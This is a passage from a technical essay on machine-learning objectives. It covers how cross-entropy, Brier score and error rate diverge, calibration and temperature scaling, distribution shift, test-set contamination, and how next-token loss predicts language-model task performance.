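The *Brier score*, which is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome, is also strictly proper. The 0-1 loss is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast on the correct side of one half has the same expected loss.

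### One probability for every cost

True probabilities let people who weigh errors differently share one spam filter. A user who counts each blocked legitimate message as $\lambda$ mistakes should block a message only when its spam probability exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If that probability is 0.97, a user with $\lambda = 9$ should block the message and a user with $\lambda = 99$ should not. Either user can change $\lambda$ later without retraining the filter. A filter that reports only the more likely label does not give the second user enough information to decide which messages to block.

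Cross-entropy is in fact a weighted sum of the costs to all such users. Let $c$ be a user's threshold for blocking, and charge that user $c$ for a blocked legitimate message and $1-c$ for delivered spam, so that $\lambda = c/(1-c)$. A spam message with a stated probability $p$ gets through to exactly the users whose threshold is above $p$, and

$$-\log p = \int_p^1 (1-c)\,\frac{1}{c(1-c)}\,dc$$

For a legitimate message the loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which is the integral of $c$ with the same weight from 0 to $p$. The error rate depends only on the user at $c = 1/2$, who has a weight of 4 in the cross-entropy. A user at $c = 0.999$ has a weight of about 1,001. The Brier score is a similar integral with a weight of 4 for every user.

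### Ten cases

These weights can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose two classifiers label the same ten messages:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the true label | 0.9 nine times, 0.001 once | 0.7 seven times, 0.4 three times |
| Correct labels | 9 | 7 |
| Average cross-entropy | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Average Brier score | 0.22 | 0.34 |

A makes fewer mistakes, but B has the lower cross-entropy. A's one mistake contributes 6.9 of its 7.9 nats. If A had given the true label a probability of 0.02 on that example instead of 0.001, its average cross-entropy would be 0.49 nats and it would be ahead on every row.

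Some users would be right to choose B. Suppose A's mistake is a legitimate message, and the mail system deletes anything with a spam probability above 0.99. The system would delete only the legitimate message if it used A, and nothing if it used B. A is better for a user who only wants the more likely label.

The Brier score is strictly proper, like cross-entropy, but it ranks A first, so the goal of estimating true probabilities doesn't determine which classifier is better here. Both losses are minimized in expectation by the true probabilities, but real models never reach that minimum, and the two losses can rank them differently.

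### Scores that keep growing

When some linear classifier gets every training label right, the training data are called *separable*, and no finite parameters minimize the cross-entropy training loss. Doubling that classifier's parameters doubles every score, which lowers the loss on every example. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this does not change the predicted labels. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the scores for as long as it runs.

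This follows from the loss being proper. A training set usually contains each input once, with one label, so that label's observed frequency for the input is 100%. The best forecast on a separable training set is therefore a probability of 1, even if the best forecast over the whole distribution is 0.7.

The boundary moves as well. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the parameters after $t$ steps are

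$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector $\hat w$ is the *maximum-margin* separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest training examples. An example with a large score $m$ on the correct side contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the closer one counts about 148 times as much as the other. If the parameters double, it counts about 22,000 times as much. In the end only the closest examples affect the direction of the updates, which turn the boundary away from them.

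The turn is very slow. The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so the boundary can still be moving when the training loss is almost zero. Meanwhile, any held-out example on the wrong side of the final boundary gets an ever worse score, and its loss grows like $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 images:

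| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 2000 | 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

They conclude that practitioners should use the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training. But most of the improvement in error came early, and the last 3,600 epochs lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points while the loss rose by half. Their main theorem does not apply directly to the network, because the network isn't linear. The theorem is also specific to gradient descent. In their experiments, the optimizer Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, did not converge to the maximum-margin separator.

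The drift can even reduce accuracy. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models with at least as many parameters as training examples, on data with noisy labels. If gradient descent runs forever, the expected loss on new data goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities stay wrong however large the training set is. If it stops at the right moment, both the excess loss and the excess error shrink to zero as the data grow. For some of these problems, any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, so in practice people have to estimate it from held-out data.

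### Rising test loss and falling test error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made this divergence widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, and cut the learning rate at epoch 250. Afterwards the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) later traced a similar rise in test loss to the misclassified images alone, while the average loss on correctly classified test images kept falling.

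To measure probability calibration, Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, the probability that the model gives to its predicted label. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 predictions and 80 are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. The networks tested in "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" were overconfident in this way. The paper's remedy was *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a model's scores by one positive number chosen on held-out data. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the predicted labels don't change.

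Newer image models are often underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this on ImageNet for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, which benefit from more pretraining and stronger regularization. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively, but it worsened EVA's calibration on badly corrupted images.

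The divergence that Guo and colleagues saw during training still appears when people fine-tune small language models as classifiers. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a model learns to choose which AI system should handle a request. Over 20 runs, its validation loss was lowest at epochs 4 to 5, but its F1 score, which like accuracy depends only on the predicted labels, rose slightly until epochs 7 to 12. In *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a classifier for Turkish texts about stuttering reached its lowest validation loss at epoch 4 and its highest average F1 score at epoch 15.

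In larger language models, validation loss can rise while performance on multiple-choice tests improves. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) explains that validation loss measures the absolute loss on the text, whereas a multiple-choice answer depends on the relative losses of the options. For instance, if the loss on the right option rises from 3.0 to 4.0 and the loss on a wrong one rises from 3.1 to 4.6, the model predicts both texts less well but favors the right option by 0.6 instead of 0.1.

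A rising validation loss can accompany damage that the task score doesn't show, and accuracy can rise partly because a model learns to finish its answers. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems kept improving over many epochs while its validation loss rose substantially. Part of the gain came from learning to stop, since models finished only 24% of their answers after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), validation loss began to rise after about two epochs while the score on the trained task stayed level. But the ability to follow other instructions got worse, and in one case its score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

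### Splitting the loss in two

Berta and colleagues use an exact decomposition to explain how loss and error can move apart. Let $f(X)$ be the model's stated probabilities and $C$ the actual frequencies of the labels among inputs that receive the same statement. Then

$$\text{expected cross-entropy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,f(X))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(C)\big]$$

where $H(C) = -\sum_k C_k\log C_k$ is the entropy of those frequencies. The KL term is the *calibration error*, and the entropy term is the *refinement error*, which is low when the model's statements separate the classes well. For example, if a filter gives a spam probability of 0.95 to a group of messages of which 80% are spam, its average loss on them is 0.64 nats. Calibration error accounts for 0.14 of this, and replacing 0.95 with 0.8 removes it without changing a single label. The other 0.50 remains unless the filter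 learns to tell the messages in the group apart.

Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, reach their minima at different epochs. The epoch with the lowest total loss therefore minimizes neither. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, which estimates the refinement error, and using the scaled probabilities. On image data, this gave a lower test loss than the usual procedure of choosing the epoch by the raw loss and scaling afterwards. It also helped on most tabular data sets with at least 10,000 examples, though the results on smaller ones were noisier.

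### Rewarding the answer or the probability

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one trains a model's answers but doesn't train it to state true probabilities (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026, *SanSi*). Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" with probability 0.7, and the model answers "yes" with probability $p$. The expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is highest at $p = 1$, so the model earns the most reward on average by always answering "yes".

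They propose a small change. The model, which returns a probability for each option in a list, samples an answer $a$ and receives

$$r = d_a - p_a$$

where $d_a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $p_a$ is the probability that the model gave it. A correct answer earns less if the model was already confident of it, and a wrong answer costs more. The update treats $r$ as a fixed number and changes $\log p_a$ in proportion to it. Since $p_k\nabla\log p_k = \nabla p_k$, the average update is

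$$\sum_k p_k(d_k - p_k)\nabla\log p_k = \sum_k (d_k - p_k)\nabla p_k = -\tfrac12\nabla\sum_k (p_k - d_k)^2$$

This is a gradient descent step on half the Brier score. (Gan and colleagues also subtract the average reward of the 32 sampled answers, which only multiplies the expected step by 31/32.) In the example, training now settles at $p = 0.7$.

The implied objective here differs from the expected reward, which in the example is $-2p^2 + 2.4p - 0.7$ and is highest at $p = 0.6$. Training doesn't stop there because the update leaves out the effect of changing $p$ on the reward.

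Gan and colleagues compared this method with supervised training on the sum of cross-entropy and the Brier score. Both models began with the same 200 supervised steps. On 10,027 test questions, the model trained with the reward had an accuracy of 71.7% and an ECE of 0.076, against 72.0% and 0.093 for the supervised model. It did somewhat worse on questions that lacked the evidence needed for an answer, confidently answering 21.6% of them, against 17.5% for the supervised model. In a separate comparison, supervised training on cross-entropy alone gave an accuracy of 71.6% and an ECE of 0.104. Gan and colleagues did not compare this method with training on the plain 0-1 reward, so the case against that reward rests on the algebra.

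### Side effects or part of the goal

Practitioners want true probabilities when decisions depend on them. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstacle ahead. Gan and colleagues note that software increasingly uses a model's probabilities to decide whether to accept an answer or pass it to someone else. In such cases the error rate is a poor target metric, and cross-entropy, its supposed surrogate, is closer to the intended goal. In a contest scored by accuracy, the probabilities matter only for the labels they produce.

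The exact penalty for confident mistakes is harder to defend as something people want. If A's mistake in the ten cases was a legitimate message with a spam probability of 0.999, cross-entropy assigns a third of the loss on it to users for whom losing a legitimate message is between 99 and 999 times as bad as receiving a spam message, whether or not such users exist. That weight is reasonable for a filter that deletes mail. For a filter that moves mail to a folder, hardly any user would consider the mistake that much worse, and the Brier score or a sum over a narrower range of thresholds would fit better.

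The unlimited growth of the scores is a side effect, since practitioners can remove it with temperature scaling without losing accuracy. The decision boundary also shifts as the scores grow, which lowered the error in the CIFAR-10 experiment but can raise it on noisy data.

How a team chooses its final model also shows which quantity it cares about. The training code in *Switchcraft* uses cross-entropy, but it decides when to stop by the accuracy of the resulting choices between AI systems. This makes sense if the relative seriousness of different mistakes will never change, but it can cause problems if it might. On tabular data, Berta and colleagues found that models chosen by accuracy often had a high cross-entropy even after temperature scaling, so a team that later needs a stricter threshold may have to train again.

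## Loss on the training sample and error in deployment

A team that has chosen a loss must still decide which examples to average it over. The average may differ between the training set, new examples from the same source, and the cases that arise in deployment.

### One loss, three averages

Let $S$ be a training sample from a distribution $P$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of the cases that the system meets in use. The *empirical risk* $L_S(f)$ of a model $f$ is its average loss on $S$. The *population risk* $R_P(f)$ and the *deployment risk* $R_Q(f)$ are its expected loss under $P$ and under $Q$. *Empirical risk minimization* means choosing the function in the hypothesis class with the lowest $L_S$, the only one of the three that a computer can calculate exactly. Two gaps separate it from the deployment risk:

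$$R_Q(f) = L_S(f) + \underbrace{R_P(f) - L_S(f)}_{\text{generalization gap}} + \underbrace{R_Q(f) - R_P(f)}_{\text{distribution gap}}$$

If $f$ is chosen before seeing the sample, the generalization gap is zero on average. But training chooses $f$ for its low loss on the sample, which makes $L_S$ too low an estimate of the population risk. A lookup table that memorizes every training example and guesses on everything else has zero empirical risk but is useless. The classical protection, described in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), is to limit the capacity of the hypothesis class, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels. With enough examples, the empirical risk is then probably close to the population risk for every function in the class at once, including the one that training picks.

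More examples from $P$ don't close the distribution gap. Suppose a program that reads dates from forms is 99% accurate on printed forms, which make up 95% of the training data, and 40% accurate on handwritten ones, which make up the rest. Its accuracy on the training data is $0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40$, or 96%. At a clinic where half the forms are handwritten, its accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.40$, or 69.5%. Accuracy can drop this much even if the generalization gap is zero.

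A second program that is 95% accurate on both kinds of form would be far better for the clinic, but minimizing the empirical error rate would select the first program, which is 96% accurate on the training sample. The first program is better only where more than 93% of forms are printed. An engineer who knows the clinic's shares can count each handwritten example 19 times as heavily as a printed one, so that the weighted training average estimates $R_Q$.

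Something similar happens on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the bird's habitat. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the worst-performing group. Kumar found the images that were exceptions to the usual match by perturbing the inputs and seeing which predictions flipped. Giving those images more influence raised the figure to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were available.

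A difference between $P$ and $Q$ is called *distribution shift*, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, as at the clinic. Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, as when spam doubles but looks the same. Under concept shift, the right label for the same input changes, as when a reader tires of a newsletter. Reweighting can correct the first two if the training data cover the new cases, but not the third, because the old labels are now wrong.

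### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks have too much capacity for the classical protection against overfitting to apply. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this by replacing the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and no regularization, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

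The generalization gap was therefore 14 points in one case and 90 in the other, with the same architecture, optimizer and training error. A bound that depends only on the network's capacity has to cover both cases. Empirical risk minimization doesn't distinguish them either, since it gives no rule for choosing among functions that all fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent does select one, and a popular explanation is that it tends to select simple functions, which generalize well. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a *class* of functions. They know of no theorem that does so for an individual function, so the popular explanation has to assume that connection.

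### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers estimate $R_P$ with a test set, which works only if the test set had no influence on the model. By 2019 they had been tuning image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They split the difference in error between an old test set $T$ and a new one $T'$, drawn from $P'$, into three parts:

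$$L_T - L_{T'} = \underbrace{(L_T - R_P)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(R_P - R_{P'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(R_{P'} - L_{T'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where sampling error was only about one point. The most recent models lost the least, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning had caused the drop. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7, so a model's score fell from 90% to 79%, or from 95% to 88%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. They had tried to reproduce $P$ but ended up with a noticeably different distribution.

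Tuning against a test set seems to have done little harm there, but language models may have trained on the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let base models, which have had only pretraining, keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, and reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval this way, complete with reference solutions. Marking every recited example as wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. That correction is severe, since the model might have solved some of those problems unaided, but two of the other models lost less than two points.

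The same paper tested finished models on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are weaker evidence of overfitting than the recitations, because the altered tasks may be harder, as the new ImageNet images were. Even a little leakage of test data into training can spoil a measurement. In experiments with models of up to 344 million parameters, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that including one copy of a test set in the pretraining data lowered the loss on that test set below the estimated minimum achievable with any amount of training on clean data.

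### Equal scores, different models

A perfectly accurate estimate of $R_P$ may still not determine how a model behaves under $Q$. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same population risk. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, and tested them on ordinary images, on heavily corrupted ones, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings:

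| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

A network's score on ordinary images barely predicted how well it classified the corrupted ones. The networks' scores on ObjectNet were close together, but two networks gave different answers on 51% of its images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

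D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between $P$ and $Q$. Some classifiers of skin lesions rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. If the marks carry information that the rest of the image lacks, the model with the lowest $R_P$ has to use them, and every well-trained model will have the same flaw. An underspecified pipeline could have returned a model without the flaw, but has no criterion for selecting it. Adding a test that resembles deployment, and choosing the model that does best on it, can solve underspecification. A conflict between $P$ and $Q$ requires different training data or a different loss.

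Pretraining can be underspecified too. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, again varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On examples that combined the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another. Two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best, about as many as a random draw would give.

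Scale may reduce the problem. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger language models trained with different seeds grow more alike late in training, while smaller ones never do. But they compared next-token predictions, where some agreement is expected because cross-entropy is strictly proper, so models close to its minimum are all close to the true distribution of the text. It doesn't follow that the models would agree on a task unlike the training text.

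### *Humanity's First Exam*

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistently language models answer easy questions. Its 544 prompts are grouped in fours, and each family contains closely related versions of one task, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and with four tries they solved every family at least once. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed across repeated tries and across the versions in a family.

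This requirement combines two kinds of consistency that *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) takes from psychometrics. *Test-retest reliability* is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and *parallel-forms reliability* is agreement between versions that should be equivalent.

Such a drop can occur without distribution shift. One model might always fail the same 3% of prompts, while another fails every prompt 3% of the time. Both are 97% accurate on average, but the first gets four tries in a row right on 97% of prompts, and the second on $0.97^4$, or about 89%. Expected loss per answer doesn't distinguish the two models, whatever the distribution, so it is the wrong target for someone who wants to leave a model running unattended.

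Kelly and colleagues included a seed question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrong at least once in four tries, so the figures don't give a failure rate for everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

### Pretraining on a chosen mixture

When a language model is trained on each piece of text only once, the generalization gap almost disappears. The parameters $\theta_t$ at step $t$ depend only on earlier text, so the loss on the next batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(\theta_t)$, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla R_P(\theta_t)$. Memorizing a passage doesn't lower the training loss unless the passage appears again.

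Repeating the training data a few times changes little. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found no overfitting after four passes over the data, but clear overfitting after 128 passes when training relied mainly on next-token prediction. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small models on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, the validation loss was lowest after 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest validation loss sooner.

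What remains is the distribution gap, and here $P$ is something the developers made. If they draw a share $w_k$ of the text from source $k$, the population risk is

$$R_P(f) = \sum_k w_k R_{P_k}(f)$$

Suppose model A has a loss of 2.4 on web pages and 1.2 on computer code, and model B has 2.5 and 1.0. If the mixture is 10% code and 90% web pages, A has the lower population risk, 2.28 against 2.35. If the shares are equal, B has the lower risk, 1.75 against 1.80. Users' requests don't follow either mixture, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that broad pretraining doesn't remove the difference between the training mixture and the deployment distribution. How well a lower next-token loss predicts useful capabilities is a separate question.

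Developers shape the distribution in later training as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping questions that a model could answer without its search tools. The developers kept a question only if a strong model's solve rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than a weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it. They chose these questions because a model could learn from them, not because users ask them often.

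### Only further parts of the procedure?

Someone who cared only about training loss would have no reason to stop training early. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues stop at the best validation loss, even though further training would lower the training loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also evaluates each model at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) improved its results on repeated data by raising weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, from 0.1 to 1.6.

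One can reply that early stopping and mixture weights are only further parts of the procedure. Early stopping picks the step $t$ with the lowest $L_V(\theta_t)$, the loss on the validation set $V$, which is also a sample. Mixture weights are coefficients in a sum, and one could describe the code completely without mentioning $P$ or $Q$.

This correctly describes what the computer does, but it doesn't explain why practitioners keep $V$ separate from $S$. If they only wanted a low $L_V$, they could train on $V$, which they regard as contamination. They also call some results mistakes when the procedure has worked as designed. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the validation score favored applying a correction at one place in a network, but applying it at another gave better test performance. The study calls the selected model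 sub-optimal, even though it had the best validation score available. That criticism makes sense only if the score was meant to estimate performance on other data.

Mixture weights provide a different kind of evidence about developers' goals. In single-pass training, sample loss and population loss nearly coincide, so developers' behavior can hardly show which of the two they care about. But they could make both losses tiny by training only on multiplication tables, and they don't, so they must choose $P$ for some reason other than low loss on it. They needn't have a definite $Q$ in mind, and they seldom write one down. Sometimes the validation data contain a guess at $Q$. For example, Kumar notes that methods for protecting minority groups typically use validation data with group labels to choose when to intervene in training.

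The reply does hold for a team that wants only a high leaderboard score and avoids training on the test set for fear of disqualification. Other teams would replace a validation set they learned was unrepresentative, even if their scores fell.

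## Next-token prediction loss and useful language-model capabilities

When a language model trains on each text only once, its training loss is close to its expected loss on new text from the same mixture. But people use language models to solve problems, write programs and answer questions, and rarely to assign probabilities to web pages. The next-token loss is therefore a surrogate for many targets, most of which nobody has defined when training begins.

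### Where the loss comes from

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens gives the loss:

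$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Let $q$ be the true distribution of documents with $T$ tokens. Like any expected cross-entropy, the expected loss is then an entropy plus a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] = \frac{1}{T}H(q) + \frac{1}{T}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how unpredictable the text is, and training can reduce only the KL term. Since cross-entropy is strictly proper, that term is zero only for a model that gives every document its true probability. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so we can't tell how much further a loss of 2.0 nats per token could fall.

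### What the average hides

Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a physics problem depends on one token, a plus or minus sign, and the model gives the correct sign a probability of 0.1. Raising that probability to 0.9 turns a solution that usually fails into one that usually works, but it lowers the average loss on the document by only $\log(0.9/0.1)/1000 = 0.0022$ nats. Raising the probability of every token by 0.22%, for instance from 0.5 to 0.5011, lowers the loss by the same amount, but no reader would notice the difference.

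The probability that a model gives the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ is $e^{-\ell(y \mid x)}$, where $\ell(y \mid x)$ is the loss on that answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that this loss has the same form as the pretraining loss but need not equal it. The pretraining loss is an average over all documents, some of which are much harder to predict than others. The question may also resemble nothing in the training text. Only experiments can show whether the average predicts task scores anyway.

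### Task scores at a given loss

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. For each set, the scores of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against the loss, so a small model did as well as a large one with the same loss. The rank correlation between loss and score was $-0.996$ on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and $-0.804$ on MMLU (exam questions).

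The correlation on MMLU was weaker because the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The same happened on three other hard tests, two of them sets of school mathematics problems. Researchers whose models all had a loss above 2.2 would have concluded that a lower loss doesn't help on these tests.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, gave the relationship a formula:

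$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here $\mathrm{Err}$ is the average error rate over a group of tasks, and the constants $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the curve to small models. The researchers trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Using runs that took a twentieth of the computation needed to train the largest model, they predicted its average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Error on individual tasks was harder to predict.

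*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had taken their 17. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. This is compatible with the accurate prediction of the average, because Gadre and colleagues had kept only tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored at least ten points above chance, and averaging cancels some of the irregularities. The average is useful to a developer who wants a generally capable model, but it isn't a reliable guide to any particular skill.

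The ranking of models can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models scored better than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but worse than C4 models with the same loss on computer code. One likely reason is that RedPajama contains more code than C4, and training on that code lowers the loss on code without helping much with conversational questions.

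More recent evidence supports using validation loss to predict task performance when the training text stays similar. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and the runs from all of them fall on a single curve of task performance against validation loss. For the harder tasks, however, it measures performance by the model's loss on the text of the correct answer. This is also a cross-entropy, so it should be easier to predict from next-token loss than the share of correct answers would be.

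### Equal losses, unequal models

Du and colleagues used the same data, tokenization and architecture for all their models. Other researchers have changed the training procedure and found that models with the same loss can differ in usefulness. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden tokens in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Even after a model had practically reached that minimum, further training improved its results on classification tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

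Liu and colleagues' most extreme comparison involved a hypothetical lookup table that represents each text by the true probabilities of its hidden tokens, and so achieves the lowest possible loss. A simple classifier trained on these probabilities did worse than one trained on the internal features of an ordinary language model. So even at its minimum, the loss doesn't determine how useful a model is for further training. Models of real text are much further from the minimum, so these differences may matter less for them.

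On real text, though, a lower loss does not always come with better task performance. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model with 64 wide layers to one with 256 narrow layers, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a significantly lower training loss but slightly worse task scores. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies the strength of weight decay. A lower pretraining loss usually went with better results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, but the setting with the lowest loss did not always give the best results.

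Longer pretraining can also lower the loss but leave the model worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, a model of about a billion parameters with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion on every task tested. After the same fine-tuning on conversations, the later checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the earlier one on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

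The two checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate (the step size) was falling, so the learning rate, rather than the amount of text, might have caused the difference. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a learning rate that fell to zero, and then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The noise raised the loss more in models that had been pretrained for longer. At some point this extra damage exceeded the benefit of longer pretraining. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

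According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), a model grows more sensitive to changes in its parameters because the learning rate falls during pretraining. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), an optimizer that seeks less sensitive parameters delayed the decline in performance in models with 60 million parameters. The loss at the end of pretraining doesn't measure this sensitivity, because it is computed only at the model's current parameters.

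### Coverage and repeated sampling

A user who can check answers doesn't need the first one to be right. *Best-of-N sampling* draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, its success rate is pass@N. For this purpose, a model needn't make correct answers likely, as long as they aren't too rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how rare they are with the *coverage profile*:

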